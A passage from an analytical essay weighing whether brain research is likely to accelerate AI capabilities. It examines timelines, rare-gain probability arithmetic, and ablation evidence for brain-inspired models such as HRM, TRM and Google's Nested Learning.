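One reply is that developers could change the hardware. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, argues that conventional computers will eventually limit learning rules based on spikes, and that neuromorphic chips could remove the limit. That may happen, but probably not soon. Lavdevant and colleagues note that the best mainstream AI chips cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to develop, so companies rarely try radical designs. They expect new chips to remain electronic,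 and think that any move to computing with light would take AI hardware even further from biology. Some of them have filed patents related to neuromorphic computing, so they are not hostile to the field.

A better reply is that many principles don't depend on the hardware. Lavdevant and colleagues list several that AI already uses: large networks of simple connected units, learning by predicting what comes next, general training followed by more specific training, and learning from rewards. They claim only that AI researchers could have taken all of these from neuroscience, not that they did. The examples are therefore weak evidence that spillovers have happened, but good evidence that a principle found in the brain can work on a computer chip. The temporal-difference error, for instance, is the same subtraction whether a dopamine neuron or a graphics processor computes it.

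The Transmitter's essay points out that digital computers also allow a far wider range of mathematical operations than neurons do. Developers have recently returned to recurrent designs, partly because transformers use so much energy, but the new versions don't necessarily resemble brain circuits. Engineers have options that evolution never had, so the brain's solution is less likely to be the best one for them. But they can still use it when it is better than anything they have found.

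The hardware argument comes closest to ruling out some spillovers. A mechanism that is useful only because signals between cells are slow and use a lot of energy is of little use on today's chips. But the argument gives little reason to rule out spillovers from principles that can be stated without mentioning cells.

### Too late to matter

Advances from neuroscience may not matter if AI developers reach their goal first. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into one index of AI capabilities. GPT-4 scored about 126 on its release in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose by about 10 points a year between the first two releases and about 16 points a year between the last two.

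Competition has also become faster. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (July 2026). In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released flagship models within ten days of one another, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

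Brain research is much slower. Schons's optimistic plan for a mouse connectome takes about five years, and he doesn't expect a human emulation until the late 2040s. Thirty years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's first paper on the visual cortex and the first practical convolutional network. With the same delay, a discovery made in 2027 would first benefit AI developers in 2057.

AI systems might also find better learning rules before neuroscientists do. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Designing a learning algorithm is a different task, but if the proof is sound, it would be rash to assume that the next big idea must come from the brain.

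The strength of this argument depends on when general AI arrives. Epoch's index can't settle that, because no score on it marks the point at which AI can do everything a person can. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in which the median expert put general AI at 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predictions, put it at 2047. Both dates are conditional on general AI arriving before 2100, and they are based on a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so general AI may well arrive earlier.

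If general AI arrives in 2032, only the next six years of brain research can affect when it arrives. If it arrives in 2050, a spillover could happen at any time over 24 years, including most of the period in which Schons expects researchers to work towards a human emulation.

People who expect general AI within a few years usually think developers already have nearly all the ideas they need, while those who expect it to take decades often think something important is missing, and brains are an obvious place to look for it. So if general AI is decades away, neuroscience has more time to contribute and is also more likely to have something AI needs. The argument that brain research will come too late mostly relies on the view that scaling will be enough.

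The 30-year delay may also be a poor guide to the future. LeCun and his colleagues had very little computing power or data in the 1980s. Today a developer can test a promising idea within weeks, and the transformer went from a research paper to the standard design for language models in a few years. Neuroscientists have also published an enormous amount of detail about the brain that nobody has fit together. If someone worked out in outline how the cortex learns, developers could look up many of the details instead of waiting for new experiments.

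The speed argument doesn't make a useful discovery about the brain less likely. If general AI is only a few years away, such a discovery will probably have little effect on when it arrives, but the argument is weak if general AI is decades away.

### A low average and a rare large gain

An episode of the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 095 Chris Summerfield and Sam Gershman*, compares principles of information processing to seeds, not all of which will scale. The spillover worry would be right if even one did. A convincing argument that neuroscience contributes little on average would not rule that out.

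Suppose that each year brain research has a 1% chance of giving AI a method that cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of 100, and otherwise contributes nothing. For comparison, the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain is a 22,000-fold gain from all algorithms between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, neuroscience's average contribution would then be:

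(0.01 × log 100) ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 5%

An average of 5% would not be enough reason to stop worrying. With a 1% chance each year, the probability of at least one hundredfold gain in 20 years would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, even though neuroscience would seem to contribute nothing in most decades.

This also limits what one can infer from a decade without a breakthrough. If the yearly chance of one were 20%, a decade without any would happen only about 11% of the time, so such a decade is fairly good evidence that the chance is lower than that. But it would happen 60% of the time if the yearly chance were 5%, and 90% of the time if it were 1%. The recent record is therefore only weak evidence that the yearly chance is close to zero rather than 5%.

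Even a large gain from brain research might bring advanced AI forward by only a few years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. Combined with a 2.5-fold yearly improvement in algorithms, that makes roughly a tenfold gain each year, so a hundredfold gain from the brain would equal about two years of progress. This is only a rough guide, because they found that the two kinds of progress aren't independent. Losing two years would still be serious for someone who thinks researchers need every available year to make AI safe.

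The calculation could also be too optimistic, because it rests on the assumption that a new method is just a more efficient way to get what existing methods would eventually achieve anyway. If brains can do something that today's methods couldn't do with any realistic amount of computation or data, such as mastering a new skill from a handful of examples, two years is an underestimate.

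## What could brain research still teach AI, and have recent attempts worked?

Brain research can greatly improve AI only if brains still do something useful better than AI does. Researchers usually name four candidates: people learn from little data, they keep learning without forgetting what they know, their brains run on about 20 watts, and innate circuits give them goals. AI has improved so much recently that each of these supposed advantages needs checking against current systems.

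### Learning from little data

Surya Ganguli, who studies both brains and artificial networks at Stanford, has pointed out that a person takes in something like 100 million words while growing up, whereas a language model trains on a trillion or more. The model's total is at least 10,000 times as large.

Those totals don't measure how quickly a learner can pick up a new task using what it already knows. AI has come close to people on at least one hard test of this ability. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The best AI model scored 0.5% at first, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September the foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard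 harness, the software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every company's model.

This would have surprised many AI researchers in 2022. That year, Zador, Escola and colleagues wrote in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that AI systems often struggle in novel situations, and that a growing number of researchers doubted scaling alone would fix this. Astra's score doesn't prove them wrong in general, because a game on a screen is much simpler than a real-world setting such as a kitchen. But AI's difficulty with novel situations is now a much weaker reason to look to the brain than it was in 2022.

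The gap in total data remains, since Astra had presumably trained on trillions of words before its first game. A developer with plenty of text may not care about this gap, but a robotics developer would, because each example takes time on a real machine.

It's also unclear how much of the human advantage comes from a better way of learning. Zador and colleagues point out that evolution gives animals most of the skills they need, or lets them acquire those skills from little experience. If most of the advantage is innate, neuroscientists looking for a remarkable learning rule may find an ordinary one in a brain that evolution had already prepared. AI developers would then have to copy what evolution built in, as well as the learning rule.

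### Learning without forgetting

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, and new training changes them. If developers train a network to translate French and then train it only on Japanese, the Japanese training changes weights that French depended on, and the network's French gets worse. So after the expensive training of a language model, developers usually leave its weights unchanged while people use it.

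*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones. The model can use what it learned in training and what is in the current conversation, but the conversation doesn't change its weights.

In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) write that people learn over seconds, hours and years, while a language model has only slow training and fast use. They say brains update and consolidate memories during sleep with little damage to older ones, but attempts to make language models learn continually have degraded their original training.

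Engineers have a partial substitute. A model can write notes for itself, or software can choose which parts of a long history to keep in the model's context, the text it can currently process. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% when the foundation used a second, which had context-management features that OpenAI had designed. Better handling of memory probably explains much of the difference, and it had no obvious basis in neuroscience.

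That may be enough for a game, but it is less likely to be enough for an assistant that should get better at its job for years, as a person does. Continual learning is still an unsolved problem, and solving it would be worth a lot of money, so developers would probably adopt a brain-derived solution quickly if it worked.

### Twenty watts

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours of energy, as Zador and colleagues note. A human brain running on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours by the age of 20, so GPT-3's training took as much energy as nearly 300 people's brains use in their first 20 years.

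The comparison makes AI look worse than it should, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 once and could then run as many copies as it liked, whereas each person has to learn to read separately. But brains are still clearly more efficient, and finding out why could speed up AI if developers were able to apply the explanation.

Zador and colleagues attribute part of the difference to algorithms. Brains contain many loops, and they somehow work out which earlier activity contributed to a later success. Doing this in an artificial recurrent network takes a lot of computation. If neuroscientists found a method that needed less, developers might be able to run it on the processors they already have.

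The rest of the difference comes from hardware. A neuron uses several orders of magnitude more energy when it fires than when it is silent, but a typical cortical neuron may fire less than once a second. Graphics processors save little energy when most units are inactive, so this finding is mainly useful to chip designers. Fellous and colleagues hope for analog chips that compute through the physical behaviour of their circuits, as brains do. Such chips wouldn't improve the algorithms, but they could still bring advanced AI closer, since cheaper computation lets developers train larger models.

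### Where goals come from

Temporal-difference learning explains how a learner comes to value events that predict a reward, but not what makes something rewarding. The monkeys in the dopamine experiments didn't have to learn that juice was good. But developers have to choose an AI system's rewards, and they mostly use people's ratings of its answers or automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

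Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who co-wrote the paper with Zador, thinks AI researchers have neglected this part of the brain's design. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that the brain trains different regions with different cost functions, and that these functions change as the brain develops. A cost function measures how badly a learner is doing. Marblestone has since argued that innate reward functions may be a large part of why people learn so efficiently.

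The 2016 paper discusses how infants might learn to recognise hands. Genes can hardly contain a picture of every hand, but they could make an infant notice when one thing sets another in motion. The first thing is usually a hand, so the infant gets a steady supply of examples without a teacher. Once she can recognise hands, she can learn the fairly sophisticated social skill of following people's gaze, because people tend to look at what they are about to pick up.

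This theory would help explain how such a small genome can have such a large effect, since the genome would only have to specify signals that make the right things easy to learn. It would also make the brain's deep, old regions, such as the hypothalamus, more interesting to AI developers than the cortex, because these regions control hunger, fear and parental care. A connectome that included them might show how innate signals reach the parts of the brain that learn.

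However, these rewards evolved for survival and reproduction, and some, such as hunger, would be no use in a company's AI. Automatic checks already work well in mathematics and programming, so Marblestone's argument is stronger for tasks where nobody can write a check, such as judging whether a conversation went well. AI systems still lack anything like the brain's set of innate rewards, but nobody has shown that adding one would make a leading system more capable.

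### The case for more transfer

Zador and colleagues think most of the work in building general intelligence is reproducing abilities people share with other animals. They quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick" that rests on much older skills of perception and movement. On this view, if developers could build AI that matched a mouse's abilities, the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be fairly small.

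They therefore propose an embodied Turing test. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and flies and work up to primates. They would design the controllers using connectomes and recordings of behaviour and neural activity. Whole brain emulation needs largely the same data, so if the programme worked, emulation research would contribute to AI fairly directly.

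AI has so far developed in the opposite order, and is much better at language, mathematics and programming than at building nests. This counts against the idea that developers must reproduce animal skills first. Fellous and colleagues still hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, though they don't think a body is sufficient. They allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and suggest that embodiment could make it "actual". This distinction matters little for the spillover worry, because a system that could do any job at a computer would be dangerous or useful whether or not its intelligence was simulated. A more practical reason to study animals is that roboticists still have a lot to learn from them about physical skill.

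Zador and colleagues also attribute the long delay between Hubel and Wiesel's recordings and modern convolutional networks to how neuroscientists are trained. They say the field has trained people mainly to improve health and to understand the brain, so few could recognise a finding that would help AI and then build something with it. They want funders to train researchers in both fields. If they're right about the cause, such training could make the next delay much shorter than 30 years.

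Most of the people making this case are brain researchers who would benefit from the funding they ask for. They could still be right, but their stake is a good reason to look at what happened when people tried to build the systems.

### Three tests for a transfer

Developers can give a network a brain-like name, and even find brain-like activity in it, when its performance owes nothing to neuroscience. A convincing transfer should pass three tests:

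1. A specific finding about the brain shaped the design.
2. Ablation shows that the component based on the finding matters.
3. The system beats a well-tuned conventional rival at a scale that developers care about.

Without an ablation that tests the brain-inspired component, the gain may come from another part of the system. An advantage over a weak baseline often disappears when researchers tune the baseline properly or give both systems more data.

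A real transfer from brain research to AI can pass these strict tests, as convolutional networks did for years. Physiology inspired them, shared filters made them much easier to train, and they beat their rivals on large collections of photographs. None of the best-known attempts since 2025 has passed yet.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released a small network that quickly became famous as a success for brain-inspired AI. Its design, described in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), is based on three features of the brain. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower ones. The levels also work at different speeds, seen in slow theta waves (4–8 cycles a second) and fast gamma waves (30–100 cycles a second). Feedback connections let the brain refine an answer repeatedly.

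The model (HRM) accordingly has a fast module and a slow one. The fast module updates at every step, while the slow module updates only once every T steps and stays fixed in between:

fast state ← f(fast state, slow state, puzzle), at every step

slow state ← g(slow state, fast state), at every T-th step

An ordinary recurrent network tends to settle on an answer early, and further steps change almost nothing. In HRM, each change in the slow state gives the fast module a new starting point, so its later steps remain useful. The program reads its answer from the slow state after several cycles. An outer loop then feeds both states back in for another attempt, up to 16 times in all.

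Wang and colleagues tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark from the same foundation as ARC-AGI-3. Each task shows two or three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. HRM has 27 million weights and trained on about 1,000 examples. It scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini-high, a much larger OpenAI model. It also solved 55% of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 such puzzles, and nearly all of them after training on 3.8 million.

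They also looked for a resemblance to real brains, using a measure called the participation ratio. It counts roughly how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

participation ratio = (sum of λ)² ÷ (sum of λ²)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. The ratio is 4² ÷ 4 = 4 if activity varies equally in four directions, and 1 if all the variation is in one direction. In the trained HRM, the ratio was about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one, so the slow module's was about three times as large. In the mouse cortex, the ratio is about 2.25 times as large in higher areas as in lower ones. HRM's two modules had nearly equal ratios before training, so the difference wasn't simply built in. Wang and colleagues say that this evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the difference helps the model solve puzzles.

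### What drove the score

The foundation then tested HRM on puzzles that nobody could have trained on. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. That was impressive for a network of its size and showed that the original result was genuine.

The ablations in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* cast doubt on how much the brain-inspired design contributed. The researchers replaced HRM's fast and slow modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which might explain some of the remaining gap.

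The outer loop mattered far more. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and using eight passes instead of one doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with many rounds of refinement scored over 15 points higher than one trained without them, even when both had only one pass to answer.

This probably explains why HRM looked so much better than a transformer in the original paper. Wang and colleagues compared it with a transformer of the same size that scored only 21%, but HRM also had the outer loop's adaptive stopping, so the two models differed in more than architecture. The foundation found that they performed about equally well when both had one pass.

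ARC Prize points out that HRM's outer loop resembles one in the Universal Transformer, an earlier AI design. Wang and colleagues connect the loop to the brain, citing evidence that rhythms of neural activity control when learning happens. But a developer could have taken this useful part of HRM from the machine learning literature without reading about those rhythms.

HRM is also less general than its score suggests. It receives each puzzle with an identification code and learns during training which rule goes with which code, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code wasn't in its training data. The foundation retrained it on only the worked examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out the other 560 puzzles. It still scored 31% on the evaluation puzzles' unseen test grids, compared with 41% after training on the full set. Most of its ability therefore came from fitting each puzzle's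 own examples rather than from skills learned on other puzzles.

Findings about the cortex clearly shaped HRM's two modules, but ablation tests showed that the modules contributed little.

### Removing the biology

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) went further and rebuilt HRM without the biological reasoning. She complained that the biological arguments made it very hard to see why the model had the parts it did.

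Her simpler explanation is that the slow state is the model's current answer and the fast state is a scratchpad. The model needs both, because without the scratchpad it would lose the reasoning behind its answer, and without a separate state for the answer it would have to store the answer in the scratchpad. A single network can update both states. In her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a two-layer network updates the scratchpad six times and then the answer once. It does this three times in each round, for up to 16 rounds.

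TRM beat HRM on all four benchmarks with about a quarter of the weights. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports these results, all for puzzles from public test sets:

| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without the loops | 27 million | 21.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% | 74.7% | 85.3% |
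| Grok 4 (a language model) | about 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% | not given | not given |

A 5-million-weight version of TRM without attention scored even higher on Sudoku, at 87.4%, and she used it to test changes to the design. Going back to two separate networks lowered the score to 82.4%. Splitting the scratchpad into several states, as a more hierarchical design would, lowered it to 77.6%.

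The largest drop came from restoring HRM's training shortcut, which sends error signals back through only the last two updates. This saves memory, and Wang and colleagues also considered it more plausible for a brain, since a synapse would need only recent, local information. With the shortcut, TRM scored 56.5%, about 31 points lower than when errors went back through a full cycle of seven updates. Here, a restriction that real neurons may face lowered a computer model's score.

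The brain may still have contributed something to TRM, since Jolicoeur-Martineau started from HRM, and the people who built HRM started from the cortex. Convolutional networks also simplify the physiology and still count as a transfer, but the loops that make TRM work already existed in AI. At most, the brain prompted someone to try an existing idea again. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) supports this reading, noting in its review of earlier work that HRM's gains may come largely from recurrence rather than the hierarchy.

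TRM also has not shown an advantage at scale. It won first prize for papers in the foundation's 2025 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but Grok 4 scored much higher. Adding layers to TRM made it worse at Sudoku, probably because it had too little data and began to memorise the training puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau says she has no theory of why recursion helps so much.

TRM also uses more computation than its small number of weights would suggest. Each round passes through the equivalent of 42 layers, so 16 rounds make 672. On the ARC benchmarks, the model also solves about 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with rotated grids or swapped colours, and gives the most common answer. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise finds that reusing weights mainly reduces the number of weights, not the amount of computation.

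### A planner and a model of concepts

Wolfgang Maass of Graz University of Technology and colleagues in China and Italy have tried to copy a different ability of the brain, planning. Their paper, *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2026 (TU Graz, 2026). A cognitive map is an internal model of how situations are connected, and neuroscientists have long thought that the hippocampus maintains one.

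Maass's group had earlier built a network that learns such a map by acting and predicting what will happen. It gives each situation a position in an abstract space, and adjusts the positions until each action corresponds to a step in a consistent direction:

next position ≈ current position + step for the action

This makes planning easy. Suppose the learner is at (0, 0), the goal is at (3, 1), and the available steps are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot product of each step with the direction to the goal is 3 for the first and 1 for the second, so the learner takes the first. If the goal moves, the learner can use the same map without retraining.

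The 2026 version adds randomness so that the network can generate several possible routes. This draws on the idea that brains may benefit from their neurons being unreliable. According to The Brighter Side's *Brain-inspired AI model adapts and plans without massive data centers*, the system handled physical navigation, more abstract planning and a shape-building task, and adapted to changes without retraining.

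Ideas about the brain are more central to this design than to HRM, because the map and the random sampling do the planning. But Maass told TU Graz that the work is at "a relatively early stage", and he has robots and other low-power devices in mind. Engineers already have good planning algorithms for robots, and success on a few laboratory tasks doesn't show that the new planner would beat them on the same machine with the same amount of energy. If it did, it would improve low-power planning but wouldn't obviously help anyone build a better language model.

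CATS Net, which a Chinese group published in Nature Computational Science in 2026, is a weaker example of brain research speeding up AI. One part of the network compresses what it has learned about a category into a short list of numbers, which serves as a concept. Another part uses that list to set which of its units are active when it classifies a picture. One network can pass a concept to another by sending the list, somewhat as people share concepts through words. The researchers found similarities between these concepts and human brain activity. Their main aim was to explain how people form concepts, so CATS Net is better evidence that machine learning helps neuroscience. The similarities can't show that the design would improve a leading AI system.

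### Nested Learning

Of these attempts, Google's Nested Learning is the most relevant to a leading AI company, because it addresses continual learning and uses language models. Behrouz and colleagues start from the observation that brains process information at many speeds. They note that researchers associate fast gamma waves with the senses, and slow delta and theta waves with memory consolidation. A standard transformer has only the two extremes of speed. Its attention responds to every new word, while the blocks that store long-term knowledge never change after training.

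Their Continuum Memory System fills in the range between them. It passes information through a chain of blocks that update their weights at different rates, so one might update every few hundred words and another every few thousand. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned, while the slow blocks keep it longer. If a fast block forgets something, the model may be able to recover part of it from a slower one.

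In one experiment, the group altered two versions of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights. They changed the storage blocks so they could update at different rates, and trained the models on 15 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words). The models then had to learn new categories of text in stages without losing the old ones. One set of texts contained bank customers' questions in 77 categories. The altered models did better than three alternatives, including the same Llama models with the same extra training but unaltered blocks.

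That comparison works as an ablation, and it favoured the new memory system. In another experiment, models with more levels of memory were better at answering questions about long documents. This evidence is stronger than any for HRM's modules.

The link to the brain is weaker. Behrouz and colleagues chose the update rates for engineering reasons, and their equations don't depend on brainwave frequencies. Someone who wanted a memory that was both stable and adaptable could have thought of using several speeds without knowing any neuroscience. Much of the paper is a mathematical argument that existing training methods are a kind of memory, which doesn't depend on the biology.

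Behrouz and colleagues also left out what might be the most useful part of the biology. Brains seem to consolidate memories partly by replaying recent experience, especially during sleep, and the researchers say this process is at least as important as the one they imitated. Neuroscientists know a good deal about replay, and a better account of how the brain chooses what to replay could be what a developer needs.

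The results at scale are also mixed. Hope, the group's complete new architecture, replaces standard attention as well as the storage blocks. When models had to find several facts hidden in a text of about 16,000 tokens, a transformer scored 61.4% and Hope scored 14.8%. A version of Hope that kept standard attention scored 60.8%, so the new memory system didn't help here, but it did no serious harm. On an easier search for a single password, both versions of Hope scored 100% and the transformer scored 79.8%.

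Even the 8-billion-weight model is small by the standards of leading systems, and memory that keeps changing costs more to run. To find out whether several update rates help at larger scale, somebody would have to train two otherwise identical models the size of a current flagship, one with several update rates and one without, and see which was more useful after months of work. Google is one of the few organisations that could afford the experiment.

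## Could the help AI gives neuroscience return as gains for AI?

HRM and Nested Learning borrowed from neuroscience in the traditional way, using programs that loosely imitated brain rhythms described in the literature. AI could make that kind of borrowing faster. If it helps neuroscientists record more neurons, trace more wiring and build better models, some of the results may be useful to AI developers. AI's influence on neuroscience would then increase spillovers from brain research to AI.

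The help AI gives neuroscience could return as gains for AI in three main ways. First, neuroscientists now express many findings as trained networks, which developers can run and modify directly. Second, developers can use brain recordings as extra training data. Third, AI systems that do research could search neuroscience for ideas and test them with few resources.

### Findings that are already code

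Hubel and Wiesel described the cat's visual cortex in words and diagrams, so Fukushima had to invent a network that behaved roughly as they described. A group that builds a digital twin of a mouse's cortex today already has a trained network. A developer can attach some of that network's layers to her own model and see whether the model improves, without first working out what the cortex does.

But a brain model can be in the right format and still be useless to a developer because it consists mostly of guesses. Schons describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. The researchers had to guess how the neurons were connected, using a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron about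 600 synapses, five to ten times too few.

Digital twins learn from recordings of real neurons, but a twin that predicts how neurons respond to a film doesn't show how they learned to respond that way. A developer therefore can't get the brain's learning rule by copying a twin, though she can still use the twin to train another network.

### Rewarding a network for resembling a brain

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, added a second term to a network's loss, the cost function that training reduces:

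total loss = task loss + α × mismatch with the brain

The larger α is, the more the network gains by resembling the brain. The difficulty is that no unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so there is no obvious way to measure the mismatch. The researchers solved this by comparing pairs of images. If two images produce similar activity in a mouse's visual cortex, they should also produce similar activity in the network. With similarity measured on a scale from −1 to 1, the mismatch for one pair is:

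mismatch = [arctanh(similarity in the network) − arctanh(similarity in the mouse)]²

The arctanh function stretches the ends of the scale, so a difference between 0.8 and 0.9 counts for more than one between 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose two images have a similarity of 0.6 in the mouse and 0.2 in the network. Arctanh converts these to about 0.69 and 0.20, so the mismatch is (0.20 − 0.69)², or about 0.24. If training raises the network's similarity to 0.5, the mismatch falls to about 0.02. The finished network needs no brain data to run.

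The team showed mice 5,100 grey photographs while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time. They then trained networks to sort small grey pictures into ten categories and tested them on pictures with random noise added. At the highest noise level, the network with the brain term got about 50% right and an ordinary network about 20%. The brain term slightly lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Similarities taken from another vision network, or shuffled so that they no longer matched their images, also improved accuracy on noisy pictures, but by less.

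This gain depended on machine learning's help to neuroscience. A mouse's neurons respond so variably that similarities calculated directly from the recordings didn't give the AI system the same boost. Li and colleagues first had to train an encoding model, a small network that predicts the neurons' responses, and then calculate the similarities from its predictions, which contained no random noise.

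Researchers got similar results with monkeys. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) reports that training a network on monkey recordings alongside its usual task made it more robust. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, used recordings from a later stage of visual processing. Their networks became more resistant to adversarial attacks and behaved more like people. But according to *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), earlier work had left it unclear whether brain data could significantly improve the recognition of complex natural images.

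The mouse data later proved unnecessary. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) noticed that the similarities in the 2019 experiment correlated at 0.83 with the images' pixel similarity. They replaced the mouse data with a simple rule. The network should treat two images as nearly the same if their pixel similarity is above 0.8, as opposites if it is below −0.8, and as unrelated otherwise. Networks trained with this rule were about as robust as those trained with mouse data, and both were vulnerable to the same additional type of attack.

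Engineers could also make networks robust more directly by training them on the manipulated images. Attias and colleagues say their rule doesn't match the robustness of the best networks trained this way. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) suggests that such networks may now match the robustness of the corresponding neurons in the brain.

The mouse experiment still contributed something, because Attias and colleagues took their loss function from it and might not have tried the pixel rule otherwise. But the spillover was small, because better recognition of noisy pictures, though useful, wouldn't bring advanced AI much closer.

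### Speech, text and movement

Language is a more important test, since the leading AI systems are language models. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) used functional MRI scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They took three small models that process recorded speech and trained them further to predict each listener's brain activity.

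Two of the three models became 30% better at predicting new activity in brain regions that process meaning. This figure measures how well the models predict brain activity, not how well they understand speech. All three also improved on most of the speech tasks, such as identifying words and working out what a speaker wants done. The exception was recognising emotions, where one model improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse. Training on scans that didn't match the audio made the models worse, so the right brain data mattered.

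But Moussa and colleagues also replaced the scans with the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model from Meta. On the two tasks where brain data had helped one of the speech models most, Llama 2's activity helped slightly more. The gain from brain data shrank as the speech models got larger, although it grew with more of that data.

For text, Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested the value of brain-like features by removing them. They trained models to get worse at predicting the brain activity of people reading stories, while still predicting the next or missing word as well as before. As a control, they put other models through the same procedure with the brain scans in the wrong order. The less brain-like models did worse overall on a benchmark of more than 200 datasets covering skills such as grammar and reasoning.

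This is good evidence that language models use some of the same information as brains, but weaker evidence that developers need brain data, because the models had already learned that information from text. Merlin and Toneva also trained models to resemble the brain more closely. These models beat the controls in every setting, but in some settings the original models did better without any extra training. A developer would care most about the comparison with the original models. Even the largest model in the study had only about a billion weights.

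Brain data may be more useful for controlling movement. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, trained networks to move a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. They rewarded the networks when patterns in their internal activity matched patterns recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys reaching for targets. As a control, they used only the monkeys' recorded hand movements. The table gives the median squared error for one type of network, a transformer, in square millimetres:

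| Source of extra data | No extra data | Hand movements | Brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey 1 | 24.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Monkey 2 | 31.4 | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Monkey 3 | 28.2 | 16.8 | 15.9 |

Across both types of network tested, brain activity reduced the squared error by 13–73% compared with no extra data. In the best case, the typical miss along each axis roughly halved, from about 5.6 to 2.9 millimetres. Hand movements alone gave most of the benefit. In 18 comparisons, including some with targets that the networks had not trained on, brain activity gave the lowest error in ten and hand movements in eight.

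When Kapitonova and Ball pooled the results, brain activity did significantly better than hand movements on two of the three sets of targets. So the monkeys' brain activity seems to have supplied something that their hand movements didn't. But filming a hand is far easier than implanting electrodes, and the simulated task was simple. The researchers also work for NeuroMentum AI, a company that may benefit from interest in the method.

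### What a brain recording is worth

Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, offer a theory of when such gains should occur. Pitkow also worked on the 2019 mouse experiment. They compare a learner that has only labelled examples of a task with one that also has brain recordings, and ask how many more labels the first learner would need to do equally well. If the recordings are worth v labels and the second learner already has n, it saves this share of the labels:

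saving = v ÷ (n + v)

In the model, v has an upper limit. Even infinitely many recordings are worth only a fixed number of labels, because brains respond to somewhat different features from those the task requires. The limit is higher when the labels are noisy, and falls to a quarter if the mismatch between brain and task doubles. If the limit were 100,000 labels, a developer with 100,000 labels could save up to half, while one with 10 million could save only about 1%.

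The recordings help because they show which features of the input to ignore. If neurons don't respond to some feature of a picture, a learner can guess that the feature probably doesn't matter without needing thousands of labels to find out.

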